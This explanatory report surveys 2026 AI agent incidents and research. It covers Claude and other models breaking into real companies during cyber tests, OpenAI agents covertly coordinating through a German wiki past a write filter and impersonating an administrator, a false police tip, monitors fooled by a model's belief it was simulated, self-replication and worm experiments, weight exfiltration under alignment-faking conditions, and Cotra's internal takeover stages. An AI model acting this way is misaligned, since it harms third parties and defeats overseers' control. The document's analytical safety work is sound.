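AISI had opened its connection on purpose, but in another series of tests the developers believed there was no connection. The Hugging Face attack had prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it published the results on 30 July as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environment. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

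In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a made-up company that happened to share its name with a real one. When it had trouble reaching the made-up company, it attacked the real one, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself again that everything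 was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

In the last of the six runs, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found that the company had no connection to the exercise.

Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. An OpenAI model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, and used login details it found there to operate the site. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems and changed them, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In a Reuters story carried by The News, an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May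 during another of Irregular's tests. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

All of these tests lacked the safeguard of isolation from the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that somebody should have checked the connections before the tests began, and that live monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in bounds.

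In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic withdrew this description in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It had also restarted its models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw, to test whether they would act differently.

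When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the run without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and that the model was reckless about harm while pursuing its task.

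The restarts also showed that the research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking on most of its other attempts. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, going ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also reports that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in these four incidents. This assessment excluded AISI's test, in which the same model had edited its posts and invented a witness.

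### The agents that took over a German wiki

All the agents so far had orders to hack something, but in a case that came to light on 4 September, OpenAI's agents were only supposed to look things up. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the findings of the Nightingale collective, a small group of researchers who searched for traces of AI agents on the internet. They found that agents working on timed research tasks were using DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board, leaving each other answers to save time.

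The agents began posting there on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ", which would be deleted last. According to the researchers' account in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), some made edits under a name that looked the same as an administrator's. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but there was one last burst at the start of July.

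eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intended these agents to read the web but not write to it. OpenAI's filter relied on the assumption that a request to read a page can never change the page, which isn't true of some very old wiki software, so the filter did not block all writing. The first person known to have acted against the messages was a volunteer looking after someone else's website. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents settled on the same obscure wiki. Willison suspects that the model learned about the wiki in training, so each new agent started with that information.

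In a smaller case at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the police tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", the company wrote (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

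### Incident counts and measured rates

Several organisations collect cases like these. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. *Scheming in the Wild*, by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counts 698 incidents. These totals don't show how often agents misbehave, because neither source reports how many times agents did the same kind of work without trouble.

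The number of incidents on a list is roughly the number of times people run agents, multiplied by the chance that a run goes wrong and by the share of bad runs that somebody notices and reports. A list can double because any one of these doubled. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often per run as the old one but people run it twenty times as much, the list grows twice as fast even though each run is safer.

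The wiki case shows how much can depend on d. After the Nightingale report, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 more sites that the agents had used, and told Reuters that there was almost certainly more to find. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The agents had used the sites Yoon counted between May and July, but the number of known sites grew in September because people had started to search for them.

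METR's list depends heavily on who publishes incidents. Of its 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models, and only 3 from OpenAI. Another 18 are cheating attempts that METR picked from its own tests because they were interesting. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

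Clerical errors also make incidents harder to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. It has at least three entries for the German wiki, and anyone adding them up would find three incidents in three different years. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges them with the attack on Hugging Face.

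Rates can be calculated for some of these cases. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8 percent. Anthropic's first search found break-ins at real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates aren't comparable measures of Claude's safety, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action in one hard exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic counted only break-ins across a huge range of test runs.

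Low rates can still produce many incidents. AI News reports that OpenAI uses one of its models to check tens of millions of work sessions by its internal coding agents, and that the most common kinds of misbehaviour each affect less than 1 percent of the traffic. One percent of ten million sessions would be 100,000. Obsolete describes a similar calculation by the safety researcher Tim Hua for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic had reported that the model tried to reach the internet in roughly 0.05 percent of its training episodes and succeeded about one time in five, or once in 10,000 episodes. Hua estimated from public data that the model succeeded about 10,000 times in total, and that training probably rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in training but did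 not become more frequent as it went on.

When Anthropic rebuilt parts of the 2026 incidents as simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time on a task with no permitted solution. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way roughly 30 percent of the time on the same task.

The drop from about 80 to about 30 percent suggests that developers can train some of this behaviour away. But Anthropic is unsure how well it set up its simulations, and so how worrying the 30 percent is. The newer models did harm in those simulations only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

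### Rogue agents or careless operators

Headlines called these agents "rogue", a word that Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, criticises as a headline-friendly anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. Many security specialists would blame the people running the tests. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents as containment failures, whose outcome depended on the same security basics as in the past three decades. BTW Media makes a similar point about Anthropic's tests: "The prompt described a wall that the network had not built." On this view, it hardly matters whether a model can tell a real company from an invented one, because a properly built test would prevent it from reaching the real one. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that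 they had open internet access and no filters.

An operator who tells an agent to break into a company and then connects it to real companies has been negligent, regardless of how the agent works internally. Closing the connection would have prevented every break-in in Irregular's tests, and network limits would have kept AISI's agents off GitHub. The agents had been told to attack something, and nobody has shown that any of them pursued a goal unrelated to its task.

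Negligence explains how the agents could reach strangers, but not why they attacked them. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that the models in AISI's test had been through their alignment training. Anthropic's guidelines tell Claude to "basically never" lie to or deceive anyone it deals with, yet it invented people to deceive a programmer. Transformer argues that better test environments will not solve the problem, because models in ordinary use have internet access, and some customers and employees can use versions without the filters.

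The most useful evidence comes from cases where operators made the same mistakes but the models behaved differently. All seven models in AISI's test had the same open connection, and two misused it. In Anthropic's restarts, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when it saw signs that it lacked permission, so clearer instructions might well have prevented its incident. Mythos 5 continued despite increasingly plain signs that it was on the real internet. Ignoring those signs is a fault in the model, and it would matter wherever operators had made a mistake.

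A model's belief that everything is simulated also weakens one of the defences operators would like to rely on. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning also concluded that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

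As Obsolete notes, a system can follow a badly designed reward and escape human control at the same time, so attributing the Hugging Face attack to faulty rewards does not rule out that an agent went rogue. Several of these agents did go rogue in the sense that they did what their operators plainly would not have wanted and carried on after recognising signs of that, though none had an agenda of its own.

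### How serious the incidents were

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, rates loss of control on a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). An incident reaches Level 2 when it moves from a test environment into systems in real use and several warning signs point to the same underlying problem. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), IST put the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's first three incidents and the AISI case at Level 2 because the agents in each one acquired resources without permission. It found the AISI case the most worrying because it also involved deception and manipulation.

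IST also found that all these incidents shared three conditions: the testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some path to the internet. It published this on 6 August, a month before the wiki case became public. The wiki agents were doing research, not practising attacks, so switching the filters back on for hacking tests would not address cases like theirs.

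The scale measures the degree to which control was lost rather than the damage done. It therefore puts both Mythos 5's package, which ran on 15 real systems, and its attempt on the open-source project, which did no known harm, at Level 2. IST also describes the incidents as having happened in deployment, which is only loosely true because every agent was being tested, although the targets were in real use.

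METR grades the incidents by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Some of the 44 incidents came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run without their developer's knowledge or outside its control. METR judged that these agents had shown nowhere near the ability needed to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

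## Experiments in which AI models copy themselves to other computers

To survive people's attempts to shut it down, a rogue deployment would have to make new copies faster than they removed the old ones. Much simpler programs have done this. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would set their machines to falsely report one, so he made the worm install itself one time in seven even on computers that reported having a copy. This rate was far too high. Copies piled up on the same machines until they became unusable, and the worm spread much faster than Morris had intended. By a common estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

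Morris wanted to expose weak security without breaking anything. A court convicted him anyway, and in 1991 an appeals court ruled that the government did not have to prove he meant to cause a loss.

An AI model is harder to copy than Morris's worm. Self-replication means that a model sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. A population of copies that kept itself going would need:

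- access to new machines
- the model's weights
- software to run the weights and connect the model to tools
- computing power, which the copies would have to steal or pay for
- a way to survive when people try to remove them

Since 2024, researchers have shown AI models breaking into other computers, copying model weights onto them, installing the software needed to run those weights, and running on the computers' processors. The models did this in test environments and mostly against easy targets. None of the experiments included people trying to remove the copies.

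### The first tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two openly available models could copy themselves. An agent built on a model from Meta made a separate, running copy of itself in 50 percent of trials, and one built on a model from Alibaba did so in 90 percent. When the group tested 32 systems in 2025, 11 succeeded.

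The task was easy because the copying took roughly 30 steps of ordinary command-line work, which language models do well, and the agents did not have to break into anything. The result showed that a model could handle its own weights and software, but not that it could get them onto somebody else's computer.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI), whose cyber test went wrong in July 2026, had earlier tested the separate skills a model would need to copy itself. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five models on 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, obtaining the weights, setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running. None of the models could do everything. A later AISI report found that models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the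 machines. AISI also warned that a model might pass every task separately and still fail to combine them.

### Breaking in and copying the model

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested hacking and self-copying together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests, and they excluded runs in which the agent refused the task.

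| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
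| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. The number in each model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Their results show how well they can break into other computers and set up a model there.

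Success rates rose quickly between model generations, from 6 to 81 percent in nine months for Claude and from 0 to 33 percent in seven months for GPT. Among the open-weight models, the newest and smallest did best.

Most of the models found it easier to break into the server than to produce a working copy there. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control every time and usually transferred the weights, but it seldom got the copy to respond. Air and colleagues note that a 32-billion-parameter model in the Fudan group's tests copied itself 70 percent of the time when it had access to the target from the start.

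The researchers made the break-in simple by giving each server one easy flaw and no defences. Exploiting the flaw led to a login for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely expose in this way. The prompt named the target and told the agent to replicate. Each server also had GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, with enough memory for the model, and disk space for up to 119 gigabytes of weights. Few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test whether a model could find them.

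The model was public, so its weights were also available on Hugging Face. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked this out without anyone suggesting it and downloaded the weights instead of copying them from the first machine.

### How long a chain of copies would survive

Palisade tested whether a copy could go on to make another, since a replicator that makes one copy and stops is not much of a threat. In its best-known run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no one intervened after the first prompt. Palisade had set up each machine so that the next target was easy to find. It stopped the run after the third copy, which was working and could have carried on.

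That run shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The better guide is a series of separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, in which the researchers saved a successful copy and used it as the attacker for the next round. It produced a working copy in 19 percent of attempts on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. If each copy gets one try, the chance of completing all three hops is

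0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. These rates exclude refusals, which were common and varied widely with the target and the wording of the prompt. Counting every refusal as a failure lowers the chance to about one in 11,000.

The percentages fell because the copies failed more often while moving the model and starting it up, not because they got worse at hacking. They gained full control of the second and third targets more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the first.

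Retries make completing the chain much more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten attempts at each hop, the three chances rise to about 88, 61 and 46 percent, and the chance of completing the chain rises to about 25 percent. With 50 attempts at each hop, the chance of completing the chain is about 95 percent. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 50 attempts of that length would take a day or two per hop.

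This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. An agent that can't find any way into a machine will not get in on the fiftieth try, and 49 failed attempts give a defender many chances to spot it. But a replicator can try many different machines, and it needs only a few of them to be badly protected.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* a worm they had built around an open-weight model small enough to run on one high-end GPU. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and connected devices, and let it spread for seven days each time without human help.

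An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws it uses. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, spread through a flaw that had had a fix available for months. The experimental worm instead examined each machine and worked out an attack for it. It also read public security notices during the run and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended.

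Guan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test of what the worm can achieve by retrying failed attacks. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, about 62 percent of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept trying on the difficult machines until an attack worked.

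Most of the copies did not have their own model, though. The worm installed one only on machines with a suitable GPU, and copies elsewhere sent their reasoning requests to those machines. At first, the requests went to GPUs outside the network, which represented machines the worm had taken over earlier. The worm therefore needed some powerful computers, but it could use them to spread to many weaker ones. If one GPU machine went down, the copies could send their requests to another.

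The network was also much easier to attack than a real company's, because every machine had at least one flaw that the researchers had planted and no security software monitored the network for intruders. Guan and colleagues had built an elaborate harness that kept track of what had failed, supplied advice on hacking and made the model abandon approaches that were not working. They say that small models do badly without this kind of help. They also left out features that would have hidden the worm, so the experiment gives little indication of how long it would have lasted against real defenders. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary measures would still block the worm's routes: dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and fixing known flaws.

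The researchers had not told the worm to improve its own code, but several times it rewrote parts of that code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. They had expected that the worm might be able to reach anything inside the machine, so they had put all the containment outside the machine.

### Small models on household devices

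Both studies needed expensive GPUs, which are scarce and often closely watched. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether a self-replicating model could do without them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they concluded that small models might be only months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

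The researchers tested the parts separately. To find out whether the hardware could run a useful model, they split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it would need almost half an hour to write a page. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

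To test spreading, the researchers simulated eight Android devices on cloud computers and put a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in order.

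Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been told to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Nolan quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its headline claimed. Other critics pointed out that the model controlling the worm did not run on the devices, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

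The last objection matters most, because the only model that could spread was too large for cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman called the results an upper bound because the targets were unprotected, and wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their warning rests on a projection that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. A small model that matched it in this test would still have to get past the passwords.

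Saxton's own experiment suggests that the smallest models are unreliable. He put a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that runs his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. But small models can improve with practice without changes to their weights. When the models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The agents on OpenAI's message boards had helped each other in much the same way.

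### Whether a model would try

All these experiments measured capability, meaning what a system can do if it tries. The researchers told the models to replicate or designed the software to make them do so. An accident in which a model spreads on its own initiative also requires propensity, meaning a tendency to try.

There is less evidence on whether models tend to copy themselves, and the results depend heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they controlled a group of computers and were under pressure in their work. In an earlier experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its own weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without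 that training. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025, although the models' scores on tests of their ability to replicate had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years.

An agent doing ordinary work can also release software that spreads itself. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting orders, telling each to move a shared program into a different programming language. Nobody had asked for self-replicating malware, but the agents used it to attack one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. The agents spread malicious code, not their own weights, so this is weaker evidence that a model would copy itself.

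The agents in the July attacks had strong practical reasons to keep working after their runs ended, and they left notes, files and stolen keys for other agents to use. They did not need to copy their weights because OpenAI kept launching new agents. Replication might be more useful to a model with a long task and no such successors, for the reasons Omohundro gave in 2008.

A person could also start the spread deliberately, for example by releasing an AI worm to steal from a few companies. That would be misuse, but if the worm spread far beyond those companies, much of the damage would be accidental, like the damage Morris caused. The author of an AI worm that can rewrite its own code would have even less control over it than Morris had over his.

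### How quickly the copies could multiply

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 after 30 days, which is few enough to overlook, and about 1.05 million after 60 days. At that rate there would be over a billion after 90 days, but in practice growth would slow before then as the copies ran out of vulnerable devices.

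Palisade's copies each took less than an hour to make. If every copy could immediately find a new target and always succeeded in copying itself, the number of copies would double 20 times in less than a day. The supply of vulnerable machines would therefore limit the spread much more than copying time would.

The calculation so far leaves out removal. Whether the population grows depends on R, the average number of successors that each copy makes before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. Each generation is larger than the last if R is above 1. If R is below 1, the generations shrink until the population dies out, even though individual copies still sometimes replicate. In that case, one copy leads to a total of 1/(1 − R) copies on average, counting itself, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9.

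To double every three days without any removals, a copy has to make a new one about every 4.3 days (3 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If defenders remove each copy after four days on average, R is about 0.9 and the spread fails. If they take ten days, R is about 2.3 and the number of copies doubles every 5.3 days. Removal that is too slow to stop the spread can still delay it considerably. In this case, there would be about 2,600 copies after 60 days instead of a million.

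Air and colleagues base the figure of ten days on a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which gave it as the median time to detect an intruder. Owners of television boxes may never check for one. Cleaning a machine also helps only if someone closes the way in, because otherwise another copy could get in the next day. A single fix can push an ordinary worm's R below 1 almost everywhere at once, but if a worm found a different way into each machine, defenders would have to do more of the work one machine at a time.

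### Finding and shutting down a population of copies

The July attack on Hugging Face shrank when the agents' runs on OpenAI's computers ended. Ending such runs would not stop copies that had their own weights and ran on other people's machines.

METR (2024) analyzed how large a population of self-copying AI models could grow if it funded itself, a scenario it called rogue replication. In this scenario, models get loose through theft, open release or their own escape, then earn money and spend it on more computing power. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. If the agents captured 5 percent of the market for one kind of fraud, in which criminals impersonate business contacts by email to get payments, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy hardware through shell companies or use ordinary gaming GPUs. METR also thought the authorities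 would probably find it impractical to shut down many hidden clusters of computers, as long as the agents were good at staying anonymous.

This argument concerned agents more capable than any that existed in 2024, and several of its steps remain untested. To take 5 percent of a criminal market, the agents would have to compete with experienced criminals, who would have AI too. METR itself decided not to prioritize replication in its evaluations and to concentrate on more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations. OpenAI and Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as an ability that called for special safeguards, but both have since loosened their rules. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases, and Anthropic removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, some months before its own researchers published their warning about household devices.

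People could probably contain a population of self-copying AIs, at least with current models. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 300 million times larger than Slammer, a 376-byte worm that spread around the world within minutes in 2003. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* think that moving so much data around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. The copies would also need GPUs, whose owners pay for the electricity and tend to notice when somebody else is using them, though this would be less of a problem for unauthorised copies inside an AI developer's own data centres. Defenders would have more computing power and better models than the copies.

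Air and colleagues are less confident that such copying would be detected. Large transfers of weights and new model servers are routine wherever people work on AI, and the agents in the experiments moved the files and set up the copies differently each time.

For now, a model that copies itself faces a trade-off between capability and concealment. A large model can break into more machines and do more with them, but it needs scarce hardware that is relatively easy to monitor. A small model can hide on devices that nobody checks, but it is slow and makes many mistakes. The worm built by Guan and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by letting weak machines use strong ones for reasoning, though defenders then had fewer important machines to find. As small models improve, the trade-off becomes less severe, and containing a replicator depends more on how quickly people respond.

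In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three drastic options for stopping a rogue AI if ordinary measures failed. The first was to shut down the internet worldwide. The second was to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics below. The third was to release specialised software that would hunt the AI or crowd it off the machines it was using. Vermeer found that none of them was a dependable solution and that they could do enormous damage themselves.

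To shut down the internet, the operators of thousands of independent networks would have to cooperate, and the shutdown would cut off hospitals, payments and the defenders' own communications. Copies of the AI already on local machines could keep running and spread again once the connections came back. Software built to hunt an AI across the world's computers would itself have to spread without permission and resist removal, so its makers would risk losing control of it, much as Robert Morris lost control of his worm in 1988.

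## How a hidden AI operation inside an AI company could lead to a takeover

AI copies spreading across the internet would have to steal or pay for every computer they ran on. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, worries more about agents that stay inside the company that built them. In late August 2026, just after the investigators published their findings, Cotra described how agents could set up a rogue deployment there and how it could grow into a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the company and then of governments. The sequence has four stages:

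1. Agents start a rogue deployment on their developer's own computers.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to find it.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the operation as the company trains them.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, and governments and armed forces come to depend on the same models, until the hidden operation is in a position to seize power.

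### What Cotra claimed

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Cotra as writing that the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is an impression of distance, not a probability. It is measured from the typical reward hack of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests that its code had to pass. Cotra judged the distance by how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their plans were, and how much they deceived. There is no agreed scale for any of these, and the second half of the distance may be much harder to cover than the first.

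Cotra also expected that within about six months, by around the end of February 2027, leading models would be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment. This forecast covers only the first stage, though some readers took it to mean that AI would take over within six months. Cotra gave no date for the rest and said only that it "seems plausible" that a takeover could follow. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra added that agents might already be capable of the first stage, and that the forecast assumed the companies' security would not improve dramatically.

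The six-month figure applies to what agents can do. Cotra was more tentative about whether they would try, but suggested that another increase in willingness as large as the one between early 2026 and July could lead agents to try very hard to keep such a deployment going.

### Why the agents would not need to escape

An AI developer's data centres already hold the weights, software and chips that an escaped copy would have to find elsewhere. Employees start new agents all day, and an agent with an employee's level of access could do the same. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 hidden agents running this way. If the company were running a million agents of its own, it would unknowingly pay for 1,000 more, which would add about 0.1% to its computing bill.

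The company's spending on new models would also make the operation more capable. An escaped copy keeps the abilities it had when it left, unless it can train a better model on stolen hardware. Agents that stay inside are close to each new model as soon as the company finishes training it. Cotra therefore worries much less about openly available models on outside machines. By the time open models can do something like the Hugging Face attack, the models inside the leading companies will be far ahead. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, mentioned a forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will own most of the world's computing power from 2028.

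Staying inside has a serious drawback, though, because a company that discovers rogue agents in its data centre can switch the machines off. Clearing a worm off the internet requires thousands of strangers to clean their own machines, so an escaped population might survive long after everyone knows about it. An internal population lasts only while nobody knows about it, or while nobody who knows is willing to stop the work, so Cotra's argument depends heavily on concealment.

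### Whether agents could start one, and whether they would

METR had assessed this risk before the attack. For the assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined shutdown.

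The agents finished projects that would take an expert days or weeks when they could easily check whether their work was succeeding, as in a search for software flaws. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills a hidden operation needs most. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It finished this assessment in mid-March, almost four months before the July attack.

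The companies also had some control over what METR could publish. They could ask for private details to be removed, and any of them could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of its information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think mattered much to the result.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could not launch more agents, because each had a fixed task and budget. Cotra thinks they would probably have started a rogue deployment if one of them had found an easy way. Inside Hugging Face, they built a "self-respawning fleet" (the company's technical report, quoted by Patel) across 11 machines. The company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. The models were running at OpenAI, so the fleet preserved only the agents' access to Hugging Face.

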